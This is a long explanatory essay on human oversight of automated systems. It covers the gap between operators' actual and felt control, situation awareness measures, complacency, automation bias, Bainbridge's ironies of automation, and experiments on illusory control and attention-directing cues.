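# Feeling in Control of an Automated System: How Displays, Overlays and Controls Affect Real Oversight

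## What it takes to control an automated system

In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task while a person, usually called the operator, sets its goals, watches its progress and steps in when something goes wrong. Pilots supervise autopilots this way, control-room crews supervise power stations, and drivers supervise cars that steer and brake for themselves. A growing number of people also supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out long chains of actions on a computer on someone's behalf.

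Operators work through displays and controls, and many never touch the process itself, so they can feel in control of a system when they are not. Actual control is the operator's ability to change what the system does, in time and in the intended way. Felt control is the operator's sense of having that ability, which may be right or wrong. An operator whose felt control exceeds their actual control has an illusion of control. Most of the evidence about this gap comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and much of it from cockpits and industrial control rooms.

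### Four conditions of actual control

A laboratory task shows what controlling an automated system involves. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) put 56 engineering students in charge of a simulated life-support system for a remote space capsule. Five subsystems automatically keep oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range. Nine malfunctions can upset the oxygen or nitrogen supply, including a leaking valve, a stuck valve and a broken sensor. When one occurs, a master alarm comes on and a clock starts. The operator has to find the cause, which for most faults means clicking open two to four readings, each visible for only ten seconds. The operator then has to pick the right repair from a menu and run the affected subsystem by hand for the minute the repair takes. If the choice was wrong,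 the alarm light stays red and the operator has to keep running the subsystem by hand.

To stop a failure in an automated system, the operator must notice it, understand it, act in time, and have an action that works. Actual control requires all four conditions, including for pilots and plant operators.

In an invented example, an operator notices 90% of failures, understands 80% of those she notices, and acts in time on 70% of those she understands. When she acts in time, her action works in 95% of cases. Each step looks fairly reliable, but she stops fewer than half of all failures (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95 ≈ 0.48). Out of 100 failures, she misses 10, misreads 18, understands about 22 but acts too late, and acts in time on two or three without useful effect.

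The same invented figures show where an improvement would pay. A perfect stop button, with 1 in place of 0.95, would lift the total from 48% to about 50%. More warning time, enough to raise 0.7 to 0.9, would lift it to 62%. To stop 90% of failures with four equally good steps, she would need each step to succeed more than 97% of the time. (Each figure assumes success at the step before. Four separate averages, measured on different sets of failures, could give a wrong answer when multiplied, because a failure that is hard to notice may well be hard to understand too.)

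She would overestimate her own success rate. She never noticed ten of the failures, so by her count she stopped 48 out of 90 rather than 48 out of 100.

### Situation awareness and its measurement

Noticing a problem and understanding it are both part of situation awareness. Most of the field uses the engineer Mica Endsley's model, which divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what comes next. An operator in the capsule reaches the first level when she sees that the oxygen reading has dropped, the second when she realises that a valve is leaking and the sensor is fine, and the third when she can tell that the oxygen will leave its safe range before the repair is finished. CNA, an American defence research organisation, describes nearly the same sequence and calls the result a dynamic mental model of one's environment.

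One of two well-known ways to measure situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed. It needs a simulator, which the experimenter freezes at moments the operator cannot predict. The experimenter then blanks the screens and asks questions such as what the oxygen level is now, which valve is open and which reading will leave its range next, and scores the answers against the true state of the simulation. This gives an objective score, but the method interrupts the work and covers only what the experimenter thought to ask about.

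The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a questionnaire that operators complete after a task. Its common form has ten scales in three groups: the demands of the situation on attention (D), the attention the operator could supply (S), and the operator's understanding (U). The score is U − (D − S), so it rises with understanding and falls when demand exceeds supply. SART is easy to administer and works outside a simulator, but operators cannot lower their ratings for things they do not know they missed. A SART score is therefore close to a measure of felt control, and studies that compare such ratings with measured awareness are one of the main sources on the illusion of control.

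Neither method is a standard. According to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), testers often have to show that a new system maintains or improves situation awareness, but they have no single agreed way to quantify it. In 2024, De Winter and Eisma called the concept itself invalid, citing work by Bakdash and colleagues in which measures of awareness correlated poorly with performance. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) rejects their argument as cherry-picking and holds that Parasuraman, Wickens and Sheridan refuted the underlying critique in 2008.

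Given the four conditions, a weak correlation between awareness scores and performance would not be very surprising. An operator can answer every SAGAT question correctly and still have too little time to act, or a control that does nothing. Awareness scores reflect what the operator notices and understands, so assessing actual control requires measuring the other two conditions separately.

### Out of the loop, complacency and automation bias

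An operator is out of the loop when she has lost track of an automated process and is slow or unable to take it over. Several habits can lead to this state, including two that have similar names in the literature and often occur together.

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. For example, after the capsule has run smoothly for two hours, the operator might stop opening the oxygen graph and miss a slow leak that is still too small to set off the alarm. She misses it because she checked too seldom, not because anyone advised her wrongly. One missed failure does not prove complacency, because a very reliable system warrants few checks, and an operator who checks at a sensible rate will still miss a failure now and then.

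Automation bias means relying on an automated system's recommendation, or on the absence of one, instead of checking the evidence oneself. For example, when an alarm comes on and a diagnostic aid reports a stuck valve, an operator might order that repair at once, without opening the readings that would have shown a faulty sensor. She would be paying attention to the system but following its advice without checking it.

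How often people act on an aid's wrong advice varies a great deal. Manzey and colleagues report two earlier studies with the life-support task in which the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. In one, 21% of participants acted on it, and in the other, 75% did. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed to verify the diagnosis, and this tendency to check incompletely was stronger in people who had never seen the aid fail in training. Among participants who had checked everything, only a minority made the error. So in this task, automation bias was largely complacency towards the aid. In their own second experiment, however, Manzey and colleagues found signs that some people looked at the contradicting evidence and discounted it, and that others looked at it without taking it in.

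They also describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on in-flight icing, in which pilots had to tell ice on the wing from ice on the tailplane. One aid identified the type of icing, and a second also recommended what to do. Both improved pilots' decisions considerably when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, mostly because they followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Pilots' decisions suffered more when the aid also recommended actions.

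### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the most influential paper in the field, is about why skilled people end up out of the loop. Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, where a computer keeps temperatures and flows steady and a person takes over in abnormal conditions. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one would expect.

Designers think of operators as unreliable and automate as much as possible. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate. In a plant, the computer may handle normal running while the operator handles start-up and abnormal conditions. The operator's job is therefore an arbitrary collection of rare, hard tasks.

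Operators also lose manual skill when they don't use it. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and makes the process swing around its target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner again. When she takes over and the readings swing, she cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she is controlling it badly. She also takes over when something is wrong, which is when she needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

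Operators' knowledge also fades when they rarely use it. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching cannot replace that experience. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would lack those skills.

The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. An operator who must take over from automation in seconds hasn't had that time, so she has to act on the little she can see.

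Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance to explain why the operator can't be expected to watch the system all along. They found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write a log does not solve the problem either, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Nor can the operator check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the plant installed the computer for being faster and more precise than she is. At most, she can judge whether its results look acceptable.

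Automation can also hide a developing fault. A controller that keeps correcting for the fault holds the readings steady until it can correct no further, and by then the fault may be beyond anyone's control. Her design rule is therefore that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

These points threaten all four conditions. Vigilance and hidden faults affect noticing, unused knowledge affects understanding, the missing half hour affects acting in time, and rusty skill affects whether the action works. The same points also affect how much in control operators feel. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch it to manual, and she remarks that skill lets operators know they can take over if they have to. Operators without that skill are still responsible for the system but have no basis for that confidence.

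She recommends that a plant shut itself down automatically where shutdown is simple and inexpensive. Where failures develop within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If such a response can't be built and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. In other cases, operators need practice, either by controlling the live process for a short period each shift or by using a simulator. The last irony she describes is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

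The paper is an argument and reports no experiment of its own. Its hard limit of half an hour comes from laboratory studies of people watching displays, but the main argument doesn't depend on that figure. If failures are rare, and skill and attention fade without use, the conclusion holds for any operator who only watches. Dekker (2025) has since made the same criticism of the remedies in *The ironies of human factors*, arguing that training, procedures and automation mostly treat variation in what people do as a liability to suppress, although few of these measures would work without people who adapt. Bainbridge had already noted part of this problem when she wrote that it is ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

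### Does more automation make its failures worse?

If Bainbridge is right, the more a machine does for its operators, the worse they should cope when it fails. Researchers call how much the machine does the degree of automation. It rises as the machine takes on later stages of the work (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and as it does more within a stage. The capsule experiment of Manzey and colleagues compared three degrees. One aid gave a diagnosis, another added a list of actions, and the third also carried out the actions once the operator had confirmed. All three improved performance and reduced workload, but students had trouble going back to working by hand only after using the third. Complacency and automation bias appeared to the same extent with all three.

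In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis. They named the expected pattern the lumberjack effect (the higher the tree, the harder it falls). According to *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, the meta-analysis found that a higher degree of automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with worse awareness and worse performance once the automation failed. The meta-analysis measured these relationships with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

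| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments with data | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 |

The evidence is stronger for the benefit than for the harm. Five of the nine experiments on breakdowns showed the expected harm, and the other four showed none. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the analysis ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly. Its averages therefore reflect how consistently harm appeared, not how large it was.

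The best-known finding of the meta-analysis is that the harm grows sharply when automation moves from analysing a situation to choosing the action. In the six experiments that crossed this line, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because only two of the six experiments have any data on breakdowns, both from Manzey's group in Berlin. An older experiment in the pool also fits the finding poorly. In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), with 30 subjects, recovery suffered when the machine carried out the actions, whereas automating the choice among options was associated with higher awareness.

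The main objection concerns the participants, who were students in all but four of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, analysed an experiment in which licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, a working replica of a plant's control systems. The crews' computerised procedures had either no automation or one of three degrees of it. Awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack model predicted that it would fall. Neither workload nor performance during failures changed as the model predicted.

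Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, had also re-examined several simulator studies. In one, automation took a plant from cold start-up to half power while operators stood by to help. A search of the performance data found 17 probable cases of crews falling out of the loop, but after experts reviewed them, the expected decline did not appear. In another study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on performance during failures, awareness or workload, though most participants were engineers working alone. More generally, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued elsewhere that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so one cannot deduce performance in a control room from results on small tasks.

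Wickens and colleagues responded in 2020 with five objections. The most serious was that the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the aid itself, whereas in the nuclear experiment a plant valve failed to close while the computerised procedures kept working. A working aid should help a crew handle a broken valve, so the absence of harm was to be expected. They also criticised the awareness measure because it covered the importance of various plant parameters but not their current values. An operator may know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether it is open. Eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a difference, and the study had no measure of routine performance for comparison.

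Their remaining objection concerns the operators' own ratings. The crews' ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did follow the lumberjack pattern, and this result was statistically clearer (p < 0.01) than the gain in awareness (p = 0.05). Jamieson and Skraaning gave the ratings little weight because performance had not changed. If the measurements are sound, these crews felt less in control than they were, which is the opposite of the illusion of control.

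In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning respond to each objection and maintain the sceptical conclusion in full. Tao's nuclear experiments, which compared paper, electronic and fully computer-based emergency procedures, support the other side. More automation improved performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced awareness.

The objection about the valve seems to me the one that matters. It means that the nuclear experiment did not refute the lumberjack effect, but also that nobody has shown the effect in licensed crews whose procedure system misleads them. A crew with good automated procedures may handle a broken valve very well and still be helpless against a wrong instruction from the procedures. Skraaning and Jamieson have since made the meaning of failure their main subject. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) draws on three aviation events to argue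 that researchers have defined the term too narrowly in some cases and too broadly in others. Until researchers agree on a definition, any claim that operators cope well "when automation fails" needs to specify whether they had to catch a fault in the plant with the automation's help or a fault in the automation without it.

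## Where the feeling of control comes from

The nuclear crews' ratings suggest that felt control can be too low as well as too high. People cannot directly observe how much control they have, so they infer it from what they meant to do, what they did and what happened next. Psychologists have learned a good deal about where that inference goes wrong. Most of their participants were students or online volunteers doing very simple tasks, so the findings explain how an operator could misjudge her control, but not how often this happens.

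### Intention, action and result

Psychologists call the feeling of causing events through one's own actions the sense of agency. One explanation, the comparator model, traces this sense to the control of movement. When a person moves, the brain predicts how the movement will feel and look, then compares that prediction with what the person actually senses. The closer the match, the more the result feels self-produced. *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems* (Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a robot passed the movements of people's left hands on to their right palms. The touch hardly tickled when there was no delay. As the delay grew from 100 to 300 milliseconds, the touch felt less like their own doing and tickled more.

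The psychologist Daniel Wegner emphasised inference instead. In his account, people feel they caused an event when they thought of it beforehand, the event fits the thought, and they see no other plausible cause. These conditions can all hold for an event they had no part in. In one of his experiments, participants watched themselves in a mirror while a hidden helper reached around from behind, so the helper's hands appeared where their own would be. Participants who heard each movement announced in advance felt some control over the hands. In another experiment, people typed random letters for five minutes without seeing the screen, and the experimenter then asked how far they had authored certain words. They had produced none of the words, but they claimed more authorship of "deer", which they had read shortly before in a separate task.

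The two explanations are compatible. According to the theory of cue integration, people combine predictions and inferences and give more weight to whichever is more reliable at the time. Someone who presses a key and sees a letter appear at once can rely on prediction. *Time for Action* argues that predictions become less specific during a long, continuous action such as cycling to work, so people may rely more on inference. An operator who adjusts a setting and sees the plant respond ten minutes later can rely on prediction even less, so she probably judges her control largely by whether things turn out well.

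### Contingency: what a judgement of control should measure

Whether things turn out well is poor evidence of control, because they might have turned out well anyway. Researchers therefore compare people's judgements with a measure of contingency, the degree to which an outcome depends on an action:

ΔP = P(outcome given action) − P(outcome given no action)

A ΔP of 1 means the outcome always follows the action and never occurs without it. A negative value means the action makes the outcome less likely, and zero means it makes no difference.

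Suppose that a process ends safely 98% of the time whether or not the operator presses "confirm". These are the expected counts for 100 runs of each kind:

| | Ends safely | Ends badly |
|---|---|---|
| Operator presses "confirm" | 98 | 2 |
| Operator does not press | 98 | 2 |

ΔP is 0.98 − 0.98 = 0, so the button gives her no control over safety. But if she follows procedure and always presses it, she sees only the first row, which contains 98 successes in 100 presses, and she cannot work out the second probability from experience.

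Skipping the button a few times would not reliably show whether pressing it helps. Suppose that "confirm" did help, and that without it only 90% of runs ended safely, for a ΔP of 0.08. Ten runs without pressing it would still have about a one-in-three chance of all ending safely (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and the operator might wrongly conclude that the button was useless. When failures are rare, even a careful person needs to compare many runs with and without an action to learn what it contributes.

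The comparison also has to be between similar runs. For example, suppose 20 of 1,000 runs develop a fault. The operator presses an emergency stop in those 20 and saves 15 of them, while the other 980 end safely without her. Across all runs, the rate of safe endings is 0.75 with the stop and 1 without it, so ΔP is −0.25, as if the stop button caused accidents. If all 20 faulty runs would have ended badly without the stop, ΔP for those runs is 0.75. An operator's control over failures therefore has to be judged from the faulty runs, and an operator whose system rarely fails has seen few of them.

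### Why frequent success inflates judged control

In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson gave students a button and a green light and asked how much control the button gave them over the light. In some conditions it gave none. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* reports that participants overestimated their control more when the light came on often than when it came on rarely. Other researchers have since found this outcome-density effect in many tasks where the outcome was equally likely with or without the supposed cause.

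*Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* (Blanco, Matute and Vadillo, 2012) reports a computer task in which students, on average, believed they had some control over a flash they could not affect. The flash appeared on the screen for one second, and then the screen went black. Students had to bring the flash back by pressing the space bar. The instructions said that it would return after one second if they succeeded and after five if they failed, but the program had fixed the sequence in advance, with the short wait in 38 of the 50 trials. The 49 students then rated how far the flashes had depended on what they did, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their mean rating was 37, when the correct answer was 0.

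The students pressed the key in three quarters of the trials on average, and those who pressed more often judged their control to be greater. We would expect this if people give most weight to the times they acted and got what they wanted. *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) explains that people who want a result act at nearly every opportunity, so they don't find out that it would also have come without them. Acting more often also produces more coincidences between the action and the result, which seem to give them more reason to keep acting.

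In a second study, Blanco and colleagues used instructions to change how often people pressed. One group pressed in 65% of trials and gave a mean judgement of 31, while another pressed in 48% and gave a mean of 26. Pressing less often helped a little, but the second group's mean was still far from zero.

Matute and colleagues report an experiment in which some participants decided which fictitious patients should receive a drug, and others watched a replay of the same decisions and results. The drug did nothing, but both groups overestimated its effect to a similar degree. Their estimates depended on how often patients received the drug, so vanity does not seem to be the main cause of the error. An operator can therefore also overrate an automatic remedy that she only watches. If an automatic controller resets a pump whenever the pressure dips, and the pressure nearly always recovers by itself,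 she may come to trust the reset as much as one she triggered herself.

Experience may correct the error, but slowly. Matute and colleagues ran a simulation with a standard learning algorithm, in which the estimated link between action and outcome eventually fell towards zero. It fell most slowly when both action and success were frequent, as they normally are when a diligent operator runs a reliable system. People have shown the same pattern after 100 trials. *Causal illusions in the classroom* cites a study that found the error even when trials were spread out, at one a day for 24 days, and others that found it when the action made the outcome less likely.

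According to *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*, people do reliably recognise positive and negative contingencies and respond to their strength. Their consistent error is to see a positive link where there is none. An operator's belief that a control works is therefore reasonable evidence when the control makes a large, visible difference, but much weaker evidence when the process nearly always succeeds.

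Alloy and Abramson's other well-known claim, that mildly depressed people judge their control accurately, has held up poorly, while the finding that people overestimate their control is better supported. *testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Moore and Fresco in which depressed and non-depressed participants overestimated their control by similar amounts (0.53 and 0.60 standard deviations). *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022) later failed to replicate the original difference between the groups.

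The feeling of control also affects what people do. *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade* reports two experiments in which more frequent outcomes raised participants' ratings of their control over a light bulb. In the first, participants who felt more control also persisted longer as the rewards for continuing shrank. Persistence is useful when effort can still succeed, but an operator who keeps trying an ineffective control may lose time she needs for another response.

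### Does having a choice create the illusion?

The phrase "illusion of control" comes from a 1975 paper by the psychologist Ellen Langer. In her lottery studies, people who had chosen their own ticket were more reluctant to sell or exchange it than people who had received one at random, although all tickets had the same chance of winning. Langer argued that people treat a game of chance as one of skill when it involves choice, familiarity or competition, which normally belong to games of skill. Researchers have cited the paper more than 5,000 times, and textbooks present it as showing that choice makes people feel more likely to win.

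Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, expected to confirm this. They ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants and concluded that choice does not cause the illusion. They first note that Langer's studies measured reluctance to part with a ticket, which can have other causes. The tickets carried football players, letters or symbols, so people may have liked the ones they picked. They may also have expected to feel worse about giving up a winning ticket if they had chosen it.

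In the first seven experiments, participants either picked their numbers or colours in a small lottery or received them at random. Those who picked did not rate their chances higher or bet more. In two experiments with identical-looking chocolates, those who picked did not expect to enjoy theirs more. The measures could detect a real advantage from choosing. When six numbers had the same 35% chance of winning, people bet 18 cents on average whether or not they had chosen. When the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, people bet 25 cents if they could choose and 20 cents if they could not.

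Choice did appear to matter in four experiments that asked for a probability. In one with three boxes, people gave their own box a 35.6% chance if they had chosen it and 32.1% if they had not. Klusowski and colleagues attribute this gap to beliefs that some people already held. For example, some people might think that the middle box has a 50% chance and the others 25% each. Those who can choose take the middle box and report 50%, while those whose boxes are assigned at random by the computer report 33% on average. The choosers therefore look more optimistic, even though choosing did not change their beliefs.

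The last two experiments tested this explanation by asking some participants for their estimates before they had a box. The instructions said that all boxes had an equal chance, yet 33% of these participants in one experiment and 26% in the other gave unequal odds. If choosing created an illusion, people should have given their favourite box a higher chance after choosing, but they did not. In the first of these experiments, they gave it a 39.9% chance before any selection and 38.4% after choosing.

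These results undermine the claim that choice alone makes people expect more success when all the options are equivalent. They don't bear on the outcome-density effect, which concerns what people learn from repeated actions and results, because these lotteries gave participants no such history. Klusowski and colleagues also did not test competition, familiarity or active involvement, which they accept might create an illusion of control. The stakes were small, mostly a dollar or less, so the experiments are weak evidence about people who have spent years working with a system.

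Choice may also affect the sense of agency, the feeling that an action is one's own. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of how people interact with artificial agents, describes an experiment in which participants reported a stronger sense of agency the more alternatives they had. This is compatible with the lottery results, because a person can feel that an action was her own without expecting it to succeed. The evidence suggests that an operator who chooses among display settings or equivalent procedures will feel more ownership of her actions, but it gives little reason to expect that choice alone will inflate her confidence in the result.

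### Measuring the sense of agency

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people to rate how much they caused an event or controlled something. Some theorists consider these reports the only legitimate evidence of agency. But explicit judgements also depend on what people know about the task and how they describe themselves, and may differ from what they felt while acting.

Intentional binding is a less direct measure. People tend to judge the interval between a movement and the event that follows as shorter when the movement is voluntary than when a similar movement is involuntary. Experimenters can therefore ask how long the interval lasted without mentioning control. Researchers usually interpret shorter estimates as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

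Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures in a simple flight simulation. Their 13 participants worked at a French aerospace laboratory and had no particular expertise in flying. Each watched an aircraft follow a planned route until another aircraft blocked the way. The system always detected the other aircraft by itself. In the least automated condition, the participant chose a new heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. In the second condition, the system chose the heading, and in the third it also entered it. In the fourth, the system also engaged the command, and the participant only watched.

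A message then indicated whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. Participants estimated the delay between engagement and message, which was actually 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds. After each block of nine trials, they also rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. Their delay estimates grew longer and their ratings fell with each increase in automation. Within individuals, the two measures were strongly negatively correlated across the four conditions (mean r = −0.84).

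People who did less correctly felt that they had caused less, so the ratings are easy to interpret. The delay estimates are harder, because several things changed at once. In the fully automatic condition, participants had no key press of their own, so they timed the interval from a light and a sound. In the other conditions, the amount they had to do beforehand varied, and idleness can make time seem longer. The high correlation does not resolve this, because any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly over four conditions.

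Binding also depends on the delay between an action and its effect in ways that would be unexpected if it measured only control. Automation made no significant difference to the estimates at the shortest delay, although earlier studies had found that binding weakens as delays grow longer. Berberian and colleagues suggest that each task has its own window of delays in which binding occurs. Researchers also disagree about what the effect reflects. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* interprets the same result as showing that automation weakens people's perception of a causal link between an action and its effect. Perceiving that link is part of having control, but a person can also perceive it for an action she regards as the machine's. In an evaluation of a real control room, changes in binding would be weak evidence unless ratings and performance supported the same conclusion.

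### Assistance that raises felt control

*The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015) found that some assistance increases people's feeling of control, so operators may not notice when they are losing control. In the study, seventeen students steered a moving dot into a square as fast as they could. Each tap of the left or right key turned the dot by 10 degrees, after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds.

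In half of the 60 trials, the program secretly helped the students by discarding any command that would have turned the dot away when it was heading roughly towards the square. It discarded 32% of commands at the shortest delay, 44% at the middle one and 50% at the longest. At the two longer delays, students reached the square sooner with help and rated the dot as more under their control. At the shortest delay, the help changed neither their speed nor their ratings. Only one student noticed that many commands had no effect while the dot was moving towards the square, although the students had been told in the instructions that it would sometimes be out of their control.

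Wen and colleagues conclude that people infer control from success when they cannot easily match actions to effects. In their statistical model, assistance affected the ratings only through better performance. This does not prove that better performance raised the ratings, because both were outcomes of the experiment. *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018) provides more direct evidence. Participants steered a dot that responded with a delay to a target whose colour changed unpredictably between white and blue, and a trial counted as a success only if the target was white when the dot arrived. The experience of steering was almost identical in successful and unsuccessful trials, but participants reported more control after a success.

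In Wen's experiment, students' feeling of control depended on the speed of the response as well as on the result. With help and a delay of 400 milliseconds, they performed at least nearly as well as they did without help at 100 milliseconds, but they felt less in control.

The two studies differ in what people could see the machine doing. Berberian's participants watched the flight system take over their decisions and then their actions, which made it, in Wegner's terms, a plausible alternative cause of the result. Wen's students kept pressing keys throughout and saw the dot reach the square, and because the help was hidden, they had no other obvious cause to credit. The questions also differed, since Berberian asked who had caused a manoeuvre and Wen asked whether the dot was under control. Visible automation can therefore lower people's feeling of control, and hidden assistance can raise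 it.

In an experiment that Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues describe, participants guided a semi-automatic robot around obstacles with 30%, 50% or 70% of the authority over its movement. Their feeling of control depended on both their share of authority and how well the task went. Feedback showing what the automation was going to do didn't affect the feeling, nor did a longer delay. The delay result conflicts with Wen's, perhaps because the robot could operate without the participants and they had less reason to watch its response to each command.

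Whether Wen's students were under an illusion depends on what control means. They wanted to reach the square, and the discarded commands would have taken them away from it, so the system did what they intended more often. But if a student had realised halfway that the square was the wrong destination, the program would have discarded her attempts to turn away. This case is dangerous for an operator because she may not see it coming. While her goal matches the one the system is assisting, the assistance makes her more successful and makes her feel more capable. She cannot learn from that experience whether the system will obey her when the goals differ, which is when her control matters most.

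Better knowledge of the process does not guarantee a stronger feeling of control either. The nuclear crews felt more out of the loop even as their awareness scores rose. They may have sensed a real gap that the awareness test missed, or they may have been reporting, like Berberian's participants, that they had less to do. Questionnaires such as SART cannot distinguish between the two. An evaluator would need to ask crews what they felt, test what they knew about the plant at that moment, and record whether they could still change what it was doing.

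## Cues that point to what the system has detected

The hidden program in Wen's experiment helped students by filtering their commands. Many automated systems help at an earlier step, by directing the operator's attention. They might draw a box around a person in a camera image or show an arrow pointing towards an approaching aircraft. These cues help operators find what the system has detected, but they also affect how thoroughly operators search for everything else.

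Imagine an operator who watches cameras along a railway and stops the trains when something blocks the track. Software gives each object in the picture a score for how likely it is to be a hazard, and draws a box around any object whose score passes a threshold. The operator looks at the box, checks what is in it and decides whether to stop a train. Then she either searches the rest of the picture or moves on to the next camera. There are four possible outcomes:

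| Outcome | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correct cue | A box surrounds a person on the track | The operator reacts too slowly |
| False cue | A box surrounds a shadow | She stops a train for nothing, or stops believing the boxes |
| Missing cue | A fallen tree on the track has no box | She assumes that the track is clear |
| Correct cue that diverts attention | A box surrounds a person beside the track, and a fallen tree further along has none | She deals with the person and never sees the tree |

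She can discover a false cue by looking inside the box. When she misses the tree, which has no box, nothing on the screen reveals the mistake, so she mostly remembers boxes that she checked and found correct. She could therefore feel more in control while missing more of what has no box.

A lower threshold produces fewer missing cues but more false ones. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), designers typically set it low because they assume that misses are worse than false alarms. But frequent false alarms can lead operators to ignore the system's advice, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

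### Why unmarked objects get less search

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use a simple model of visual search. A person inspects objects one at a time and stops on reaching the target, which on average happens halfway through:

search time = a + nT/2

Here n is the number of other objects, T is the time to inspect and reject one of them, and a is the time to confirm the target and respond. A correct cue leads the person straight to the target, so the search time falls to a + T. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, one type of cue cut the search time for objects around a room from 10 seconds to 5. The estimates were 0.33 seconds for T and 4.6 seconds for a, so almost all the remaining time was spent confirming the target and responding.

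In this model, a cue may also make the operator less likely to notice a hazard she was not looking for. Without a cue, she inspects about half the objects on her way to the target, so she has roughly an even chance of coming across such a hazard. With a cue, she may inspect only one object, saving time by skipping the others. Real searches are less rigid, because a bright or unusual object can attract attention out of turn.

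### The cost for unexpected targets

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) measured this drawback in a study for the US Army, *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*. Their 16 participants, eight civilians and eight army personnel, sat in a room with hilly terrain projected on its walls. They wore glasses that simulated a transparent helmet display and searched for tanks, soldiers and land mines. They also watched a bar on the display and pressed a button whenever it grew past a marker.

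An arrow pointed towards every tank and half the mines, and turned into a lock-on symbol when the target came into view. The soldiers and the other mines had no cue. One trial in ten also included a nuclear device, within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The device never had a cue, but it stood out more from the background than the other targets, and participants had instructions to give it priority over them. Participants could report only one object per trial.

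The cues, which were always correct, made participants much faster at finding mines but not significantly more accurate. But participants reported the nuclear device, the most important target, only 53% of the time when it was near a cued tank, compared with 72% when it was near an uncued soldier. They still missed 28% of the devices when there was no cue, so cues were not the only reason they overlooked this rare target.

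The experiment does not show that attention narrowed, although this loss is usually described as attentional tunnelling, which means staying on one display or task so long that one misses important events elsewhere. Each trial ended with the first report, so anyone who found the cued tank first could not report the device. When participants did report a device near a cued tank, they did so sooner than when it was near a soldier, as we would expect if they either noticed the device early or ended the trial by reporting the tank. The two cases also differed in more than the cue, because the device was near a tank in one and a soldier in the other.

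If operators stop searching too soon, a procedure that makes them finish scanning the picture could help, but if the cue narrows what they notice while they search, changing the display might work better.

Yeh and colleagues also compared a world-referenced display, in which the lock-on symbol lay over the target, with a screen-referenced display, in which the symbol appeared at a fixed place and indicated only that the target was somewhere in view. Both sped up the search for mines by a similar amount. Participants with the world-referenced display reported more of the nuclear devices near soldiers (p = 0.05), and those near tanks showed a similar but non-significant trend. However, participants with this display were less accurate at telling friendly targets from enemy ones. The 1999 publication of this work by Yeh, Wickens and Seagull added a second experiment, in which a hand-held display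 further reduced the cues' negative effect on detecting unexpected targets.

### False and imprecise cues

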